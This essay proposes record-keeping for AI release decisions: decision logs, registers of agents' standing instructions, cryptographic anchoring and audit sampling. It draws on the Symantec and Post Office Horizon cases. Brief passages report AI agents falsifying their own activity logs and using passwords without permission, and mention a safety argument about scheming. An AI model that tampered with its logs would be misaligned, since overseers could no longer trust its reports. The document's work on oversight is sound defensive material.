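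Rosenbacke and colleagues want the record to show whether the decision owner accepted, overrode or ignored each challenge, so the owner should answer each one in writing. Without a written answer, an investigator can't tell whether the owner weighed the warning and rejected it or never read it. An answer also commits the owner to a reason that others can check. Rosenbacke and colleagues draw a parallel with the Tenerife air disaster of 1977, in which a junior officer doubted the captain but did not insist. Captains must now answer a co-pilot's doubts.

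The record should list who had the chance to object and what evidence they had seen, because an empty "objections" field could mean that everyone agreed or that nobody was asked. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a rule in the Babylonian Talmud under which the accused went free if every judge voted guilty, on the grounds that judges who found no argument in his defense had stopped looking for one. A company needn't block every release that draws no objections, but its board should be suspicious if a whole year of releases draws none. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also have companies publish how many decisions changed after a challenge. A company could inflate that number by staging trivial objections and accepting them, so somebody would have to read a sample of the objections.

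Software could prevent an approval from counting until every objection has an answer. Ojewale and colleagues do not propose this rule, but they allow for similar extra rules in high-risk settings, such as requiring an approval before any deployment.

The person who objects also needs protection. The chief operating officer, who has to write the reply, will know the engineer's name even if the public summary omits it. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want challengers whose pay and promotion do not depend on the decision going ahead. They compare the arrangement to the cord on a Toyota assembly line, which any worker can pull to stop production without punishment. Such independence may be hard to find at a company whose staff own shares, since a big launch could make them all richer.

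### A signatory who did not understand the evidence

The chief operating officer had the authority to sign, but she may have had little idea what two stray passwords in a week-long test implied. This problem will probably get worse. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), people at AI companies still make the consequential go/no-go decisions, but AI agents now produce so much work so fast that reviewers must either rubber-stamp it or pass the review to more agents.

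*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the decision-maker write a Personal Understanding Statement. In it, she claims to understand four things well enough to decide: the argument that the system is safe, the system and its surroundings, the decision and its consequences if it is wrong, and why the company is making this decision rather than an alternative.

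For each part of the argument, the decision-maker states how she knows it. She has "direct grasp" of a part if she could reconstruct and defend it herself. Otherwise, she can rely on "warranted deference", which means she knows what role the part plays in the argument and has good grounds for trusting the people who produced it. She must write those grounds down.

The chief operating officer also lists what she does not understand and states whether her decision depends on each item. She may not know how the testers set up their machines, and for most purposes she doesn't need to. But she overrode the objection because the testers had planted the passwords, so her decision depends on whether that made the test unrealistic. If she can't judge that, she must learn more, defer to someone and state why, or decline to decide.

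Deferring to another company's safety argument can easily go wrong. Barrett and colleagues tried their method on a fictional robotics company whose chief executive wanted an AI agent to write code for robots that work beside people. A hurried executive might have relied on Google DeepMind's existing safety argument about scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people in charge of it. But that argument covered only Google's internal use and concerned severe harm, which the reviewers took to mean more than a billion dollars, whereas the robotics company wanted to keep losses below ten million.

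Four people worked on the trial for twelve weeks, playing the roles of experts and decision-maker. Writing the statements made them admit to gaps in their understanding of a case they had helped to build. The wider analysis led them to drop the original decision to deploy the agent and invest instead in better controls and more evidence. Barrett and colleagues also devised tests of whether a decision-maker understands the case, such as defending it without AI assistance or responding to a plausible but flawed argument from an AI system. Nobody has yet taken the tests, so it is unclear whether they would distinguish an executive who understands the case from one whose staff coached her for the test. The tests also leave open what should happen when a chief executive defers to a chief technology officer, who defers to the head of research, who defers to the safety engineers.

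Even an untested statement from a signatory would help an investigator judge a later excuse of ignorance. If she wrote that she did not understand something her decision depended on and was going ahead anyway, she can hardly claim later that nobody told her. If she deferred to the testing lead for good reasons and he or she misled her, much of the blame shifts to the testing lead. Without a statement, the investigator has to argue about what the signatory should have known, as Thompson's test of negligent ignorance requires.

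### Standing instructions to AI agents

Some decisions are made once and keep taking effect. Suppose an engineer at the invented developer tells an AI agent to close every bug report that nobody has touched for thirty days, and then moves to another team. In February the agent closes January's report about the stray password, though nobody at the company had judged it unimportant. As Rosenbacke and colleagues put it, the agent stores the instruction but not the purpose, and it keeps running after the person has moved on.

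They propose a register with four entries for every agent. For this one it might read:

- **Owner:** the head of developer tools, by name
- **Purpose:** "Clear out abandoned reports so that engineers can find the live ones," in the owner's own words
- **Permissions:** read and close low-priority reports, and nothing else
- **Expiry date:** 31 January

That expiry date would have stopped the agent before February unless somebody had checked what it was doing and renewed it. The owner would have to answer for the instruction, and an investigator could judge the instruction against its purpose. It was too crude for that purpose, because a report about an agent using passwords without permission was not abandoned clutter.

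Rosenbacke and colleagues add that the system monitoring an agent should log the agent's actions, and that the agent should never write this log itself. OpenAI's agents falsified their own activity logs during the July incident.

Few organisations seem ready for this. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a survey, done for a vendor of control tools, in which 82 per cent of organisations found unapproved agents running and only one in five had a process for retiring them. They call the survey rough. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide to AI agents for small and medium-sized companies, cites a Cloud Security Alliance figure that 68 per cent of surveyed organisations cannot clearly tell human activity from AI agent activity. At such an organisation, the "actor" field in an audit trail may be wrong.

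The guide recommends both a business owner and a technical owner. This suits the way companies work, but each owner can blame the other, so the register should record which one is accountable for the purpose.

An expiry date also has no effect if nobody checks it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a technical way to enforce one. The owner issues the agent a digital credential that is designed to be impossible to forge and is tied to that one agent. The credential's permissions lapse after a fixed period, and the owner can revoke it sooner if the agent misbehaves.

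Scale is a harder problem. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, according to Pistillo and colleagues. No one could write a thoughtful entry for each, so a register at that company would probably have to list standing instructions rather than every running copy. People could still approve the monthly renewals without reviewing them, so powerful permissions need a full decision record, including objections, before anyone grants them. If a company ever lets an agent approve releases, which Pistillo and colleagues think may happen soon, the person who gave the agent that authority should be the decision owner for what it approves.

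### The cost in speed and candour

Keeping such records takes time. A judge who has to write out her reasons, for example, surely takes longer than one who doesn't. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that surgeons, pilots, auditors and judges all sign for their decisions and that "None of them is slower for it," which is hard to believe.

Their better argument is that a hospital or bank can use an AI system only as fast as it can defend the resulting decisions. A developer that can show who checked its system, and who could have stopped it, should therefore find customers sooner. They concede that this works only if customers ask for such records. If they don't, the first company to keep proper records pays for them and gains nothing. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case, arguing that strict documentation rules in aviation made liability more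 predictable without stifling innovation. However, aircraft makers work to much longer schedules than AI companies.

Ojewale and colleagues describe the overhead of their software as modest, which seems right for the software itself, since an engineer can attach it to a training run with a few lines of code. Most of the added work is thinking of reasons and replying to objections. If each of the hundreds of decisions behind a release needed a challenger and a written answer, work would slow considerably.

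A company could keep full records only for decisions whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse if wrong, and write one line about each of the others. But important decisions can look trivial, as the labelling of the January incident did, so even the one-line entries should include a name and a reason, and someone independent should read a sample of them.

The objection that records discourage candour is more serious, and the survey by Chappidi and colleagues partly supports it. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect that judging the process rather than the outcome will reduce the problem without removing it. They admit that too much personal exposure leads people to choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. A manager might also make a junior colleague responsible for the decision, as a scapegoat.

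Kierans and colleagues argue that documentation lowers the legal exposure of responsible developers, and they want companies to record how they trade off risks and why. They cite nuclear security research in which judges, attorneys and insurers confirmed that thorough governance records can reduce an operator's liability and make insurance easier to get. They contrast this with Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, where formal compliance concealed what other researchers called the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge.

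This is a good reason for a careful company to keep records, but if a manager ignored a warning, the record is evidence against her. The company's lawyers can't know in advance whether its records will show care or an ignored warning, so some will advise everyone to write as little as possible and settle difficult questions by phone.

On balance, the records seem worth keeping for serious decisions. Without them, if an engineer objects aloud to a launch that then goes wrong, her boss can deny that she said anything. But nobody has measured whether keeping them makes people more or less frank. Ojewale and colleagues suggest field experiments on whether an audit trail changes behaviour. They also warn against using the logs to monitor workers, and want companies to log who reads them. If managers searched the objections for material to use in performance reviews, employees would soon stop writing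 them.

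## How anchoring makes a log hard to rewrite

A complete record of the 9 March release would embarrass the chief operating officer after the hospital break-in, and her company owns the computers that store it. Someone with administrator rights could delete the security engineer's objection, or move the waiver's expiry date from 16 March to 16 April. An investigator who arrived in May would have no reason to doubt the altered log.

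Anchoring is a partial remedy. At regular intervals, the company computes a hash of its whole log and gives it to an outside party, who doesn't need to see the log. If anyone later changes an entry, the hash of the altered log will not match the one the outside party holds.

The methods are much older than today's AI companies. *NovaFabric* (2026), a design for recording what AI agents do, credits linked hashes to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping. It claims only its combination of established parts as new.

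### A chain of three entries

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, and the same data always produce the same value. With a good function, nobody can in practice find two different inputs that produce the same value. Ojewale and colleagues use SHA-256 in their software, which produces a value of 256 bits, or 32 bytes.

In a hash chain, the computer calculates each new hash from the new entry and the previous hash, so every hash depends on everything that came before it. A toy version with numbers instead of text shows how this works. It is insecure, and nobody should use it for a real log. If m(n) is the nth entry and h(n) is its hash, then:

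h(n) = (31 × h(n−1) + m(n)) mod 997, with h(0) = 1

"Mod 997" means the remainder after dividing by 997. The chain needs some fixed starting value, which here is 1 and in the software by Ojewale and colleagues is the word "GENESIS". For the entries 120, 45 and 300, the hashes are:

- h(1) = (31 × 1 + 120) mod 997 = 151
- h(2) = (31 × 151 + 45) mod 997 = 4,726 mod 997 = 738
- h(3) = (31 × 738 + 300) mod 997 = 23,178 mod 997 = 247

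Now a forger changes the second entry from 45 to 46. The second hash becomes 739 and the last one becomes 278. If the forger leaves the old hashes in place, an investigator who repeats the calculation will find that 46 does not produce the stored value of 738.

The toy hash function is insecure because a forger can easily cancel out the change. If he also changes the third entry from 300 to 269, the last hash is 247 again. SHA-256 has 2^256 possible values instead of 997, and nobody has found a practical way to construct a substitute entry that restores the original hash.

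### What the log's keeper can still do

Whoever keeps the log has the formula and all the entries. After changing 45 to 46, the keeper can recalculate the later hashes and store 739 and 278 in place of 738 and 247. Every link in the new chain is correct, so an investigator who repeats the calculation finds nothing wrong.

The keeper can't do this undetected if the company gave the number 247 to an outsider when it made the third entry. The investigator asks the outsider for the number, calculates 278 from the log, and knows that somebody has changed the log. She doesn't know which entry changed or what it used to be, unless she also has an older copy or some earlier anchors.

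Replaying the chain exposes a person who edits an entry, or removes one from the middle, without updating the hashes. It doesn't expose a keeper who recalculates every hash after the change. Cutting entries off the end is even easier because it requires no recalculation. If the keeper deletes 300 and its hash, the remaining log ends at 738 and still passes the check. Ojewale and colleagues therefore overstate what the chain can do by itself when they write that auditors can replay it to confirm that nobody has "altered or truncated" the trail.

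They correctly add that the timeline is complete relative to the stored log, but the investigator has reason to doubt that log. They also mention anchoring to an outside service as a way to strengthen the trail. This should be required when the company itself is under investigation. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), another design for recording AI agents, similarly concludes that a log kept within one organisation may reveal tampering, but readers still have to trust the organisation.

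An anchor also exposes truncation. The company should deposit the number of entries with the outsider along with the hash, so that the outsider can tell at once if the log has become shorter, for example if it has gone from 738 entries to 247.

### Signatures

A digital signature needs a pair of keys. The security engineer signs his objection with a private key that he keeps secret, and anybody can use the matching public key to check that the holder of the private key signed exactly those words. The log's keeper can't reword the objection without the engineer's private key. The keeper can still delete the objection and its signature and recalculate the chain, so signatures don't replace anchors.

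A signature shows only which key was used. If the whole launch team shares one key, an approval from the chief operating officer looks the same as one from her assistant. Each decision owner therefore needs a separate key, and the administrator who issues the keys must not keep copies. Even then, the chief operating officer may have signed a decision that the chief executive made in private, and the signature would not show who made it.

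*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026), which proposes a ledger of people's contributions to AI governance, warns that signing can threaten people's privacy and expose them to coercion. Its ledger lets people sign under a pseudonym or have a steward sign instead. At an AI developer, that would protect junior employees who object, but an investigator would need access to a confidential list linking each pseudonym to an employee.

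Someone who steals a signing key could forge old entries as well as new ones. *NovaFabric* builds on the work of Schneier and Kelsey, who found a way to protect entries made before the theft. The computer derives a new key after each entry and destroys the old one, so an intruder who breaks in on Tuesday can't forge Monday's entries. This helps less against a dishonest company, which could have kept a copy of the first key.

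### Merkle trees

A chain is inefficient for checking a single entry. To connect the first of a million entries to the final hash, the investigator has to work through all the others, and the company would have to give her data for each one.

A Merkle tree solves this problem. The computer hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until a single hash remains at the top, called the root. The company anchors the root. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a technical specification for public logs of website certificates, give an example with seven entries, which looks like this:

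```
            root
         /        \
      k              l
    /   \           /  \
  g       h       i     j
 / \     / \     / \    |
a   b   c   d   e   f   |
1   2   3   4   5   6   7
```

To prove that entry 4 is in the log, the company gives the investigator the entry and three hashes, c, g and l. She then does the following:

1. She hashes entry 4, which gives d.
2. She hashes c and d together, which gives h.
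3. She hashes g and h together, which gives k.
4. She hashes k and l together, and compares the result with the root that the outsider holds.

If the two match, entry 4 was in the log when the company anchored the log. The investigator has not seen any of the other six entries.

Each extra level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold, so 20 levels are enough for a million entries (2^20 is 1,048,576). Proving that one entry is in the log takes about 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. With a chain, the company might have to supply a million hashes, or 32 megabytes.

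A regulator can also use the tree to check that nobody rewrote old entries while the log was growing. Suppose the regulator received the root, k, when the log had four entries. When the log has seven entries, the company sends the new root and the hash l. The regulator hashes its own copy of k together with l, and if the result is the new root, the first four entries are still the same. Other sizes need a few more hashes, but by Laurie and colleagues' formula, a log of a million entries never needs more than 21.

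### Where to lodge the hash

A **timestamping authority** receives a document's hash, adds the time, signs both and sends them back, without ever seeing the document. The standard for this, *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, 2001), describes the result as support for a claim that something existed before a particular time. It also lets an organisation run an authority for its own internal use. An investigator should check for this, because the company would then be vouching for the timing of its own records.

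A **transparency log** is a public Merkle tree that a third party runs. Anyone can download its entries and check that new roots are consistent with old ones.

A **public blockchain** is a shared record that many computers copy, under rules that make old entries extremely expensive to change. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* mentions two existing services, OpenTimestamps and Chainpoint, that link a hash to a blockchain. A company can combine thousands of log entries into one Merkle tree and record only the tree's root on the blockchain, so it pays for only one transaction.

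| | Timestamping authority | Transparency log | Public blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company receives | A signed statement of the hash and the time | A signed promise to add the hash, and later a proof that it is in the tree | A transaction that anyone can look up |
| What the investigator must trust | The authority and its clock | The operator, unless outsiders compare what it shows them | That nobody controls enough of the network to rewrite it |
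| Main weakness | The authority may collude with the company or lose its key | The operator may show different trees to different people | The time is approximate, and the network may not last |
| What the public can see | Nothing, unless somebody publishes it | Every hash in the log | Every transaction |

*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) favours a blockchain, partly so that outsiders can check an AI agent's log without trusting the company that operates the agent. An independent timestamping authority would also allow this, but a blockchain doesn't depend on the honesty of any single outside body. That matters most if the people who check the log live in countries that don't trust each other's institutions. For a developer that answers to one regulator, sending each root to the regulator and to an unrelated timestamping authority would probably be enough. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable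 Participation* also considers a public blockchain unnecessary and suggests a signed internal log with periodic anchoring.

Designs for AI logs differ in how much protection against rewriting they include. *NovaFabric* signs the record of each agent session, has an authority timestamp it and adds it to a Merkle log. A draft standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) specifies a hash chain for agents' records, but *Agent Flight Recorder* criticises the draft for lacking Merkle trees and blockchain anchoring.

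### What an anchor proves

An anchor proves that this exact content existed by this time and has not changed since. That is very useful against somebody who edits the log after a disaster, but it doesn't establish the following:

- **Truth.** The deficient record of the 9 March release contained the words "Safety tests passed". Had the company anchored that entry, it would still be misleading, and the investigator would merely know how long it had been misleading.
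- **Completeness.** Nobody can anchor an entry that nobody wrote. *Agent Flight Recorder* states openly that completeness is not one of its goals, since it protects the events that reach the recorder and cannot guarantee that all of them do. Finding omissions takes other evidence.
- **Authorship of the decision.** The anchor doesn't identify the author, and even a valid signature leads only to a key.

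**The interval between anchors.** An anchor protects only what the company wrote before it. Suppose the developer of the coding agent anchors its log at the end of each month. The break-in happens on 30 March, so the company has until the end of 31 March to rewrite everything it logged that month, including the waiver, and anchor the new version. With hourly anchors, the chief operating officer's decision of 6 March, which she entered at 16:40, would have been protected by 17:00. Nobody knew then how the launch would turn out, so nobody had much reason to falsify the entry.

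Public logs have a similar gap. Operators may take up to a set time to add a certificate, and the root they show readers may be out of date by the same amount. Laurie and colleagues calculate that a bad certificate could be in use for twice the permitted delay, or two days if the limit is one day, before anyone can find it.

A manager could write an entry on 31 March and date it 6 March. The next anchor would show only that the entry existed by 31 March, which doesn't disprove the earlier date. But she couldn't obtain an anchor from 6 March to support it. An investigator should compare the date on each entry with the first anchor that covers it. If the log is anchored hourly, a three-week gap between the two needs an explanation, though there may be an innocent one, such as the manager typing up her notes late.

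A dishonest company could keep two versions of its log and show them to different readers. In the toy chain, it could give the hash 247 to its insurer and 278 to its regulator, then later show each of them the log that matches. Each log would pass its reader's check, and the insurer and regulator would find the mismatch only by comparing numbers. If the company signed both numbers as the hash of the same three-entry log, the two signatures prove that it cheated.

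Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that an operator can defeat their checks by showing inconsistent trees to different people. Readers could catch this by exchanging and comparing the roots they have received, which is called gossip, but the specification doesn't define gossip and advises readers to treat each log as a trusted third party. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) presents software that issues receipts for AI policy decisions. The software has no gossip and no witnesses, who are outsiders that keep copies of the roots and compare them.

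*AUDITA* (2026), a method for finding which AI agent in a group caused a harm, builds on an older system called PeerReview. In PeerReview, every machine signs its messages and witnesses audit the logs. The witnesses can tie any fault they detect to the machine responsible, and a machine that behaved correctly can always refute a false accusation.

A hash can reveal a confidential entry if the entry has only a few possible values. If an entry must be either "approved" or "refused", a journalist who has its hash can hash both words and see which one matches. To prevent this, the company adds a long random number, called a salt, to each entry before hashing it, so the journalist would have to guess the salt too.

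The company stores the salt with the entry and gives both to the investigator, who repeats the calculation. The company can't later choose a different salt to make "refused" match the hash of "approved", because that would require finding two inputs with the same hash. *Agent Flight Recorder* also encrypts each entry by default and lets the operator disclose entries one at a time. Ojewale and colleagues left confidentiality out of their prototype, so a company using it to log sensitive decisions would have to add access controls and encryption.

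Salts and encryption create a new way to obstruct an investigation. If the company loses a salt, an encryption key or the entry itself, nobody can reconstruct the content from the hash. The investigator could still prove that something was in the log and ask who was responsible for keeping it.

### Certificate Transparency and Symantec

Public logs of this kind have already been used in web security. A browser has to verify that what appears to be a bank's website really belongs to the bank. Firms called certificate authorities check who controls a web address and issue a certificate for it, and browsers accept certificates from the authorities on their lists. If an authority issues a certificate for the bank's address to the wrong person, that person may be able to impersonate the bank.

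Under Certificate Transparency, certificate authorities submit their certificates to public logs. The log's operator returns a signed timestamp, a promise to add the certificate within a set time. Browsers can refuse certificates without these timestamps, so authorities have a strong reason to log everything they issue. Browser policies often require at least two timestamps per certificate, according to an IETF draft. Laurie and colleagues explain that using different logs makes it harder for an authority and an operator to collude. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned successor in which public logging would become part of the certificate itself.

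The operators don't check whether a certificate is legitimate. They leave that to the owners of web addresses, who can watch the logs for certificates they never asked for.

*Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) reported that on 14 September 2015 an authority owned by Symantec, a security company, issued a pre-certificate for google.com without Google's permission. A pre-certificate is a preliminary version that an authority logs before issuing the real one, and the rules treat a mistake in either as equally serious. Google found the Symantec one in the public logs. It came from an internal test at Symantec and was valid for one day, and Google had no reason to think that users were at risk.

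Symantec fired staff within days (Markham, *Pre-cert misissuance*, 2015). It then reported issuing 23 test certificates without the owners' knowledge, affecting five organisations. Google found more in a few minutes using only the public logs, according to Sleevi's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2015). Symantec looked again and on 12 October, a few weeks after its first report, announced another 164 certificates for 76 web addresses and 2,458 for addresses that nobody had ever registered.

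The firings look hasty in hindsight. *CA/Symantec Issues*, a list of findings by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, reports that Symantec fired three people. It also reports that Symantec issued the test certificates from 2009 to 2015, and concludes that doing so appears to have been common practice. If so, other people at Symantec had tolerated the practice or failed to notice it for six years.

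Google ordered Symantec to log all its new certificates from 1 June 2016. It also demanded an outside audit, which had to check whether Symantec protected its internal audit logs from modification and deletion. The public logs could show which certificates existed, but anyone investigating how they were issued would need Symantec's own records.

The same division appeared in a second case. On 19 January 2017 Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, published about 270 suspicious certificates he had found in the public logs. *Symantec Response T* (Medin, 2017), Symantec's own account, traced 127 of them to CrossCert, a South Korean partner that could approve certificates on Symantec's behalf. Internal audit logs showed that Symantec's software had flagged the certificates and that CrossCert's management had authorised staff to override the flags. Mozilla added that Symantec had no process for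 reviewing those overrides, so although the evidence was available to Symantec, nobody there was responsible for reading it.

In March 2017 Google announced that the number of improperly issued certificates had grown from 127 to at least 30,000. Symantec called this "exaggerated and misleading" (The Hacker News, 2017). The two companies were probably counting different things. Mozilla's list mentions more than 10,000 certificates from CrossCert and more than 20,000 from Symantec's other partners. People outside Symantec had approved these roughly 30,000 certificates under poor supervision, but far fewer were demonstrably wrong. The public logs couldn't resolve the dispute, because a certificate looks the same whether or not somebody phoned the customer to check. CrossCert's records of those calls were incomplete.

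Punishing Symantec was difficult because so many websites depended on it. Google estimated that Symantec had issued more than 30 per cent of valid certificates in January 2015, and according to Firefox data, Symantec certificates accounted for 42 per cent of the browser's certificate checks. One website owner complained that Google was hurting 30,000 innocent bystanders. Google first proposed shortening the life of Symantec's certificates to nine months and phasing out trust in the existing ones.

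The browser makers eventually agreed on a tougher plan. According to Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), in about April 2018 Chrome would reject Symantec certificates issued before 1 June 2016, the day compulsory logging began. It would reject nearly all the rest in about October 2018. Mozilla planned similar steps for May and October. Symantec decided to sell its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, instead of building a new system that browsers would trust.

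This was accountability in Bovens's sense. Mozilla published its allegations with Symantec's replies beneath them and struck out two after Symantec answered. It also conceded that it couldn't fairly punish Symantec merely for having bad audit results, because Mozilla had received those results earlier without objecting. The browser makers then imposed a sanction. But they were hardly neutral. Google was a victim of the first incident, and it was also judging a supplier, because its own certificate authority operated under Symantec's. The process was also slow. Three years separated the google.com pre-certificate from the planned end of trust.

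Public logs worked here partly because every certificate has to pass through a browser, which can reject unlogged ones. Google also knew which certificates it had requested, so it could recognise one it hadn't. A customer who uses an AI agent has no comparable way to tell whether anyone approved its release. Cloud companies or large customers could refuse to run a model unless the developer proved that the model's approval was in an outside log. Developers would then have to log their approvals, but an engineer could still file a warning as a bug without any customer finding out.

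## Testing records for missing and false entries

Even an anchored log can have missing or false entries. To find them, the investigator has to compare the log with records that other people kept for other reasons.

Missing and false entries are common enough to be worth looking for. In a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi and colleagues, 16 per cent reported that their organisations had found problems in their records, such as missing details, and 23 per cent said colleagues had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One respondent described people who changed data in bulk to meet their performance targets, then changed it back after the audit. The respondents came from an online panel and most had five years' experience or less, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

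### The checks, in order

The investigator starts with what the company changed, because a change that nobody approved won't appear in a list of approvals. The cloud provider that hosts the coding agent keeps a log of every new version, permission and standing instruction, which neither the developer's staff nor the agent can edit. AI systems have altered records of their own activity, so the person or AI system that a record describes must not control it.

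From January to March the provider logged 200 changes, and the developer's decision log contains 188 approvals. It is tempting to conclude that 12 changes had no approval. But some approvals may be for changes that never happened, so she matches each approval to a change by its version number:

| Result | Changes |
|---|---|
| Approval matches the change | 181 |
| Approval exists, but somebody mistyped the version number | 3 |
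| Return to an earlier approved version, which needs no new approval | 10 |
| Emergency fix that nobody approved afterwards | 5 |
| No explanation | 1 |
| Total | 200 |

The other four approvals were for changes that the engineers never made. So 16 changes had no approval, although the company's rules excuse ten of them. The one change that nobody can explain happened at 23:40 on 14 March, when someone using an engineer's account removed the instruction to ask the customer before using a password. The chief operating officer had relied on that instruction when she overrode the security engineer's objection.

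Next the investigator looks for gaps in numbering. The support desk's software numbers its tickets automatically, and ticket 8815, from 15 March, is missing. A gap alone doesn't prove that someone deleted a ticket, because some software skips a number when it fails to save an entry. However, the email server still has the automatic notice sent when a customer opened this ticket, under the title "Agent no longer asks about passwords". The numbering would have shown no gap if the customer had complained by phone and nobody had typed up the complaint.

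Then she compares the dates. A week after she asks about the 14 March change, the company finds an approval for it dated 13 March. The approval mentions version 1.2.4, a number that the build software assigned at 22:55 on 14 March, so nobody could have written the document on 13 March. An anchored log would also show how late the document appeared. Before relying on a smaller discrepancy, she should check that the two systems' clocks agree by comparing their timestamps for an event they both logged.

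The minutes of a launch meeting on 16 March record that there were no outstanding safety issues. That afternoon the product manager wrote in the team's chat that customers had hated the password question and she was glad it was gone. People are usually less guarded in messages than in minutes, which they know the board may read. They also joke and exaggerate in messages, so the investigator should read the whole conversation.

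The investigator leaves the interviews until last, when she knows what to ask. She sees each person separately and asks for an account before she shows any documents. The engineer says the product manager phoned and told him to remove the question. The product manager says she only wanted it to appear less often. No log records the call, so the investigator may never know which of them is right. But both agree that nobody consulted the chief operating officer, and the engineer admits that he wrote the approval in April because his manager told him the file needed one.

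### How many decisions to check by hand

Software can match 200 changes to 188 approvals in seconds, but reading the approvals, comparing them with messages and interviewing people takes much longer. An auditor at a company with thousands of decisions therefore has to examine a random sample of them.

Suppose 5 per cent of decisions lack a record. Each decision the auditor picks then has a 95 per cent chance of having one. If she picks n decisions, the chance of finding at least one without a record is:

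1 − 0.95^n

If 5 per cent of decisions lack a record, a random sample of 59 decisions has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them, because 0.95^59 is about 0.048. If only 1 per cent lack a record, the same chance requires a sample of 299, because 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. Dividing 3 by the rate approximates these sample sizes, giving 60 and 300.

The formula assumes a large pool of decisions. In a small pool, the chance of finding a bad record is slightly higher. If 10 out of 200 changes lack a record, a sample of 59 has about a 97 per cent chance of including one of them. The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises a bad record when she sees it, which is reasonable for missing records but optimistic for false ones. If 5 per cent of records are false and she would notice only half of those, she needs a sample of 119.

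Even if every record in a sample is good, many others may be missing or false. If a company makes 10,000 decisions a year and all 59 in a random sample have good records, the true failure rate could still be close to 5 per cent, or nearly 500 decisions. If somebody has hidden a single decision, the sample has a 0.6 per cent chance of including it. Because random sampling can detect widespread carelessness but is likely to miss a single hidden decision, the auditor should check every decision that could cause severe harm and sample the rest.

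She must also draw the sample from the list of changes, because a sample of approvals can't include a change that nobody approved. The company shouldn't choose the sample or learn of it early, or staff could alter those records before she arrives.

### Release systems that require an approval

A company can prevent many of these gaps by setting up its release software to check for approval before installing a new version. The software searches the decision log for an approval containing that version's hash and stops if it finds none. Engineers then can't install a version and fill in the form a week later, or get approval for one version and install another.

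This check would have blocked the edit of 14 March only if it covered standing instructions as well as new versions. It has to cover every way staff can change the system. xAI had a review process for Grok's system prompt, but one person got around it. Software also can't stop a manager from typing "ok" 200 times without reviewing what they're approving.

Companies need an emergency exception because the engineer on call can't wait for a committee when an agent is leaking patient records at 3 a.m. But the exception is also the obvious way around the check. If the engineer who tried to make the edit on 14 March had ticked "emergency", it would have gone through.

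The exception should therefore require a second person's consent and a written reason, and the software should notify someone outside the team. The permission should expire after a day or so unless the decision owner approves the change. If the owner doesn't approve it, a named executive should have to decide what happens to the fix, because reversing it automatically could bring back the original fault.

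An investigator should count the exceptions and read the reason given for each, because a company whose staff use the exception every day doesn't really have a check. In the invented case, perhaps three of the five emergency fixes stopped live faults and two were for a sales demonstration.

### The Post Office's Horizon system

Fujitsu, which ran the British Post Office's accounting system, Horizon, let exceptional access become routine. From 2000, subpostmasters, who run local branches under contract, had to use Horizon for their sales and accounts. When it showed a shortfall, the Post Office held them responsible. Around 1,000 people faced wrongful prosecution, according to Lloyd's *Post Office scandal*, and some went to prison. By 30 September 2026, more than £1.7 billion in compensation had gone to 14,000 people.

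Horizon's records were well protected, as Fujitsu described them. Fujitsu's *Horizon Data Integrity* describes how each branch computer saved its transactions and copied them to a data centre, which put another copy into an audit trail. The system sealed that copy with a checksum, which works much like a hash, and Fujitsu held the checksum separately. Every record had a sequence number, so a missing record would leave a gap in the numbering. Fujitsu (2017) described a cryptographic seal for the online version that replaced the original in 2010. Any later change to an audit file would invalidate the seal.

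The seal protected records only once they reached the audit trail, and they could already be wrong by then. In *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, Fraser (2019), the High Court judge in a case that subpostmasters brought against the Post Office, found that bugs in Horizon had put errors into branch accounts on numerous occasions. The Post Office's own expert accepted that there was strong evidence of at least 12 bugs with lasting effects. Fujitsu's staff could also insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. Fujitsu's chief architect for Horizon confirmed that these would look like the subpostmaster's own, so sealing them would preserve a false record of who made them.

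Some transactions never reached the audit trail, or reached it late. Jenkins, in *Report on Horizon Data Integrity*, conceded a slight risk of losing transactions if the network failed and then the branch's terminal failed too. The Independent reported that a Fujitsu witness, Mr Barnes, told the public inquiry into the scandal about one case in which a technical problem had stopped messages from being copied, so they were absent from the normal audit data. Somebody reinserted them remotely a month later.

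Fraser calls the audit data a "complete and accurate record", which is hard to reconcile with that evidence or with the gaps and duplicates he mentions in the audit store. But he was surely right that the data was the best evidence available and that the Post Office should have consulted it in every serious dispute.

The Post Office relied on management data from a separate system called Credence, whose timestamps differed from Fujitsu's by an hour. In 2011 the accountancy firm E&Y found that some Credence users could alter reports without a documented request, test or approval. It also found that nobody could link certain software fixes to the requests behind them.

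In October 2012 the Post Office's Credence system wrongly showed that the subpostmaster at Lepton had cancelled a customer's £76.09 phone bill payment. He paid the Post Office the money, but he denied cancelling the payment and brought in a forensic accountant. Gareth Jenkins of Fujitsu then checked the audit data and found that the subpostmaster was telling the truth. Nobody would have checked if the subpostmaster had paid without disputing the record. Fujitsu charged for audit data above an annual allowance, apparently hundreds of pounds per request. Mr Justice Fraser saw signs that this had discouraged the Post Office from requesting the data, but he did not accept the charge as an excuse.

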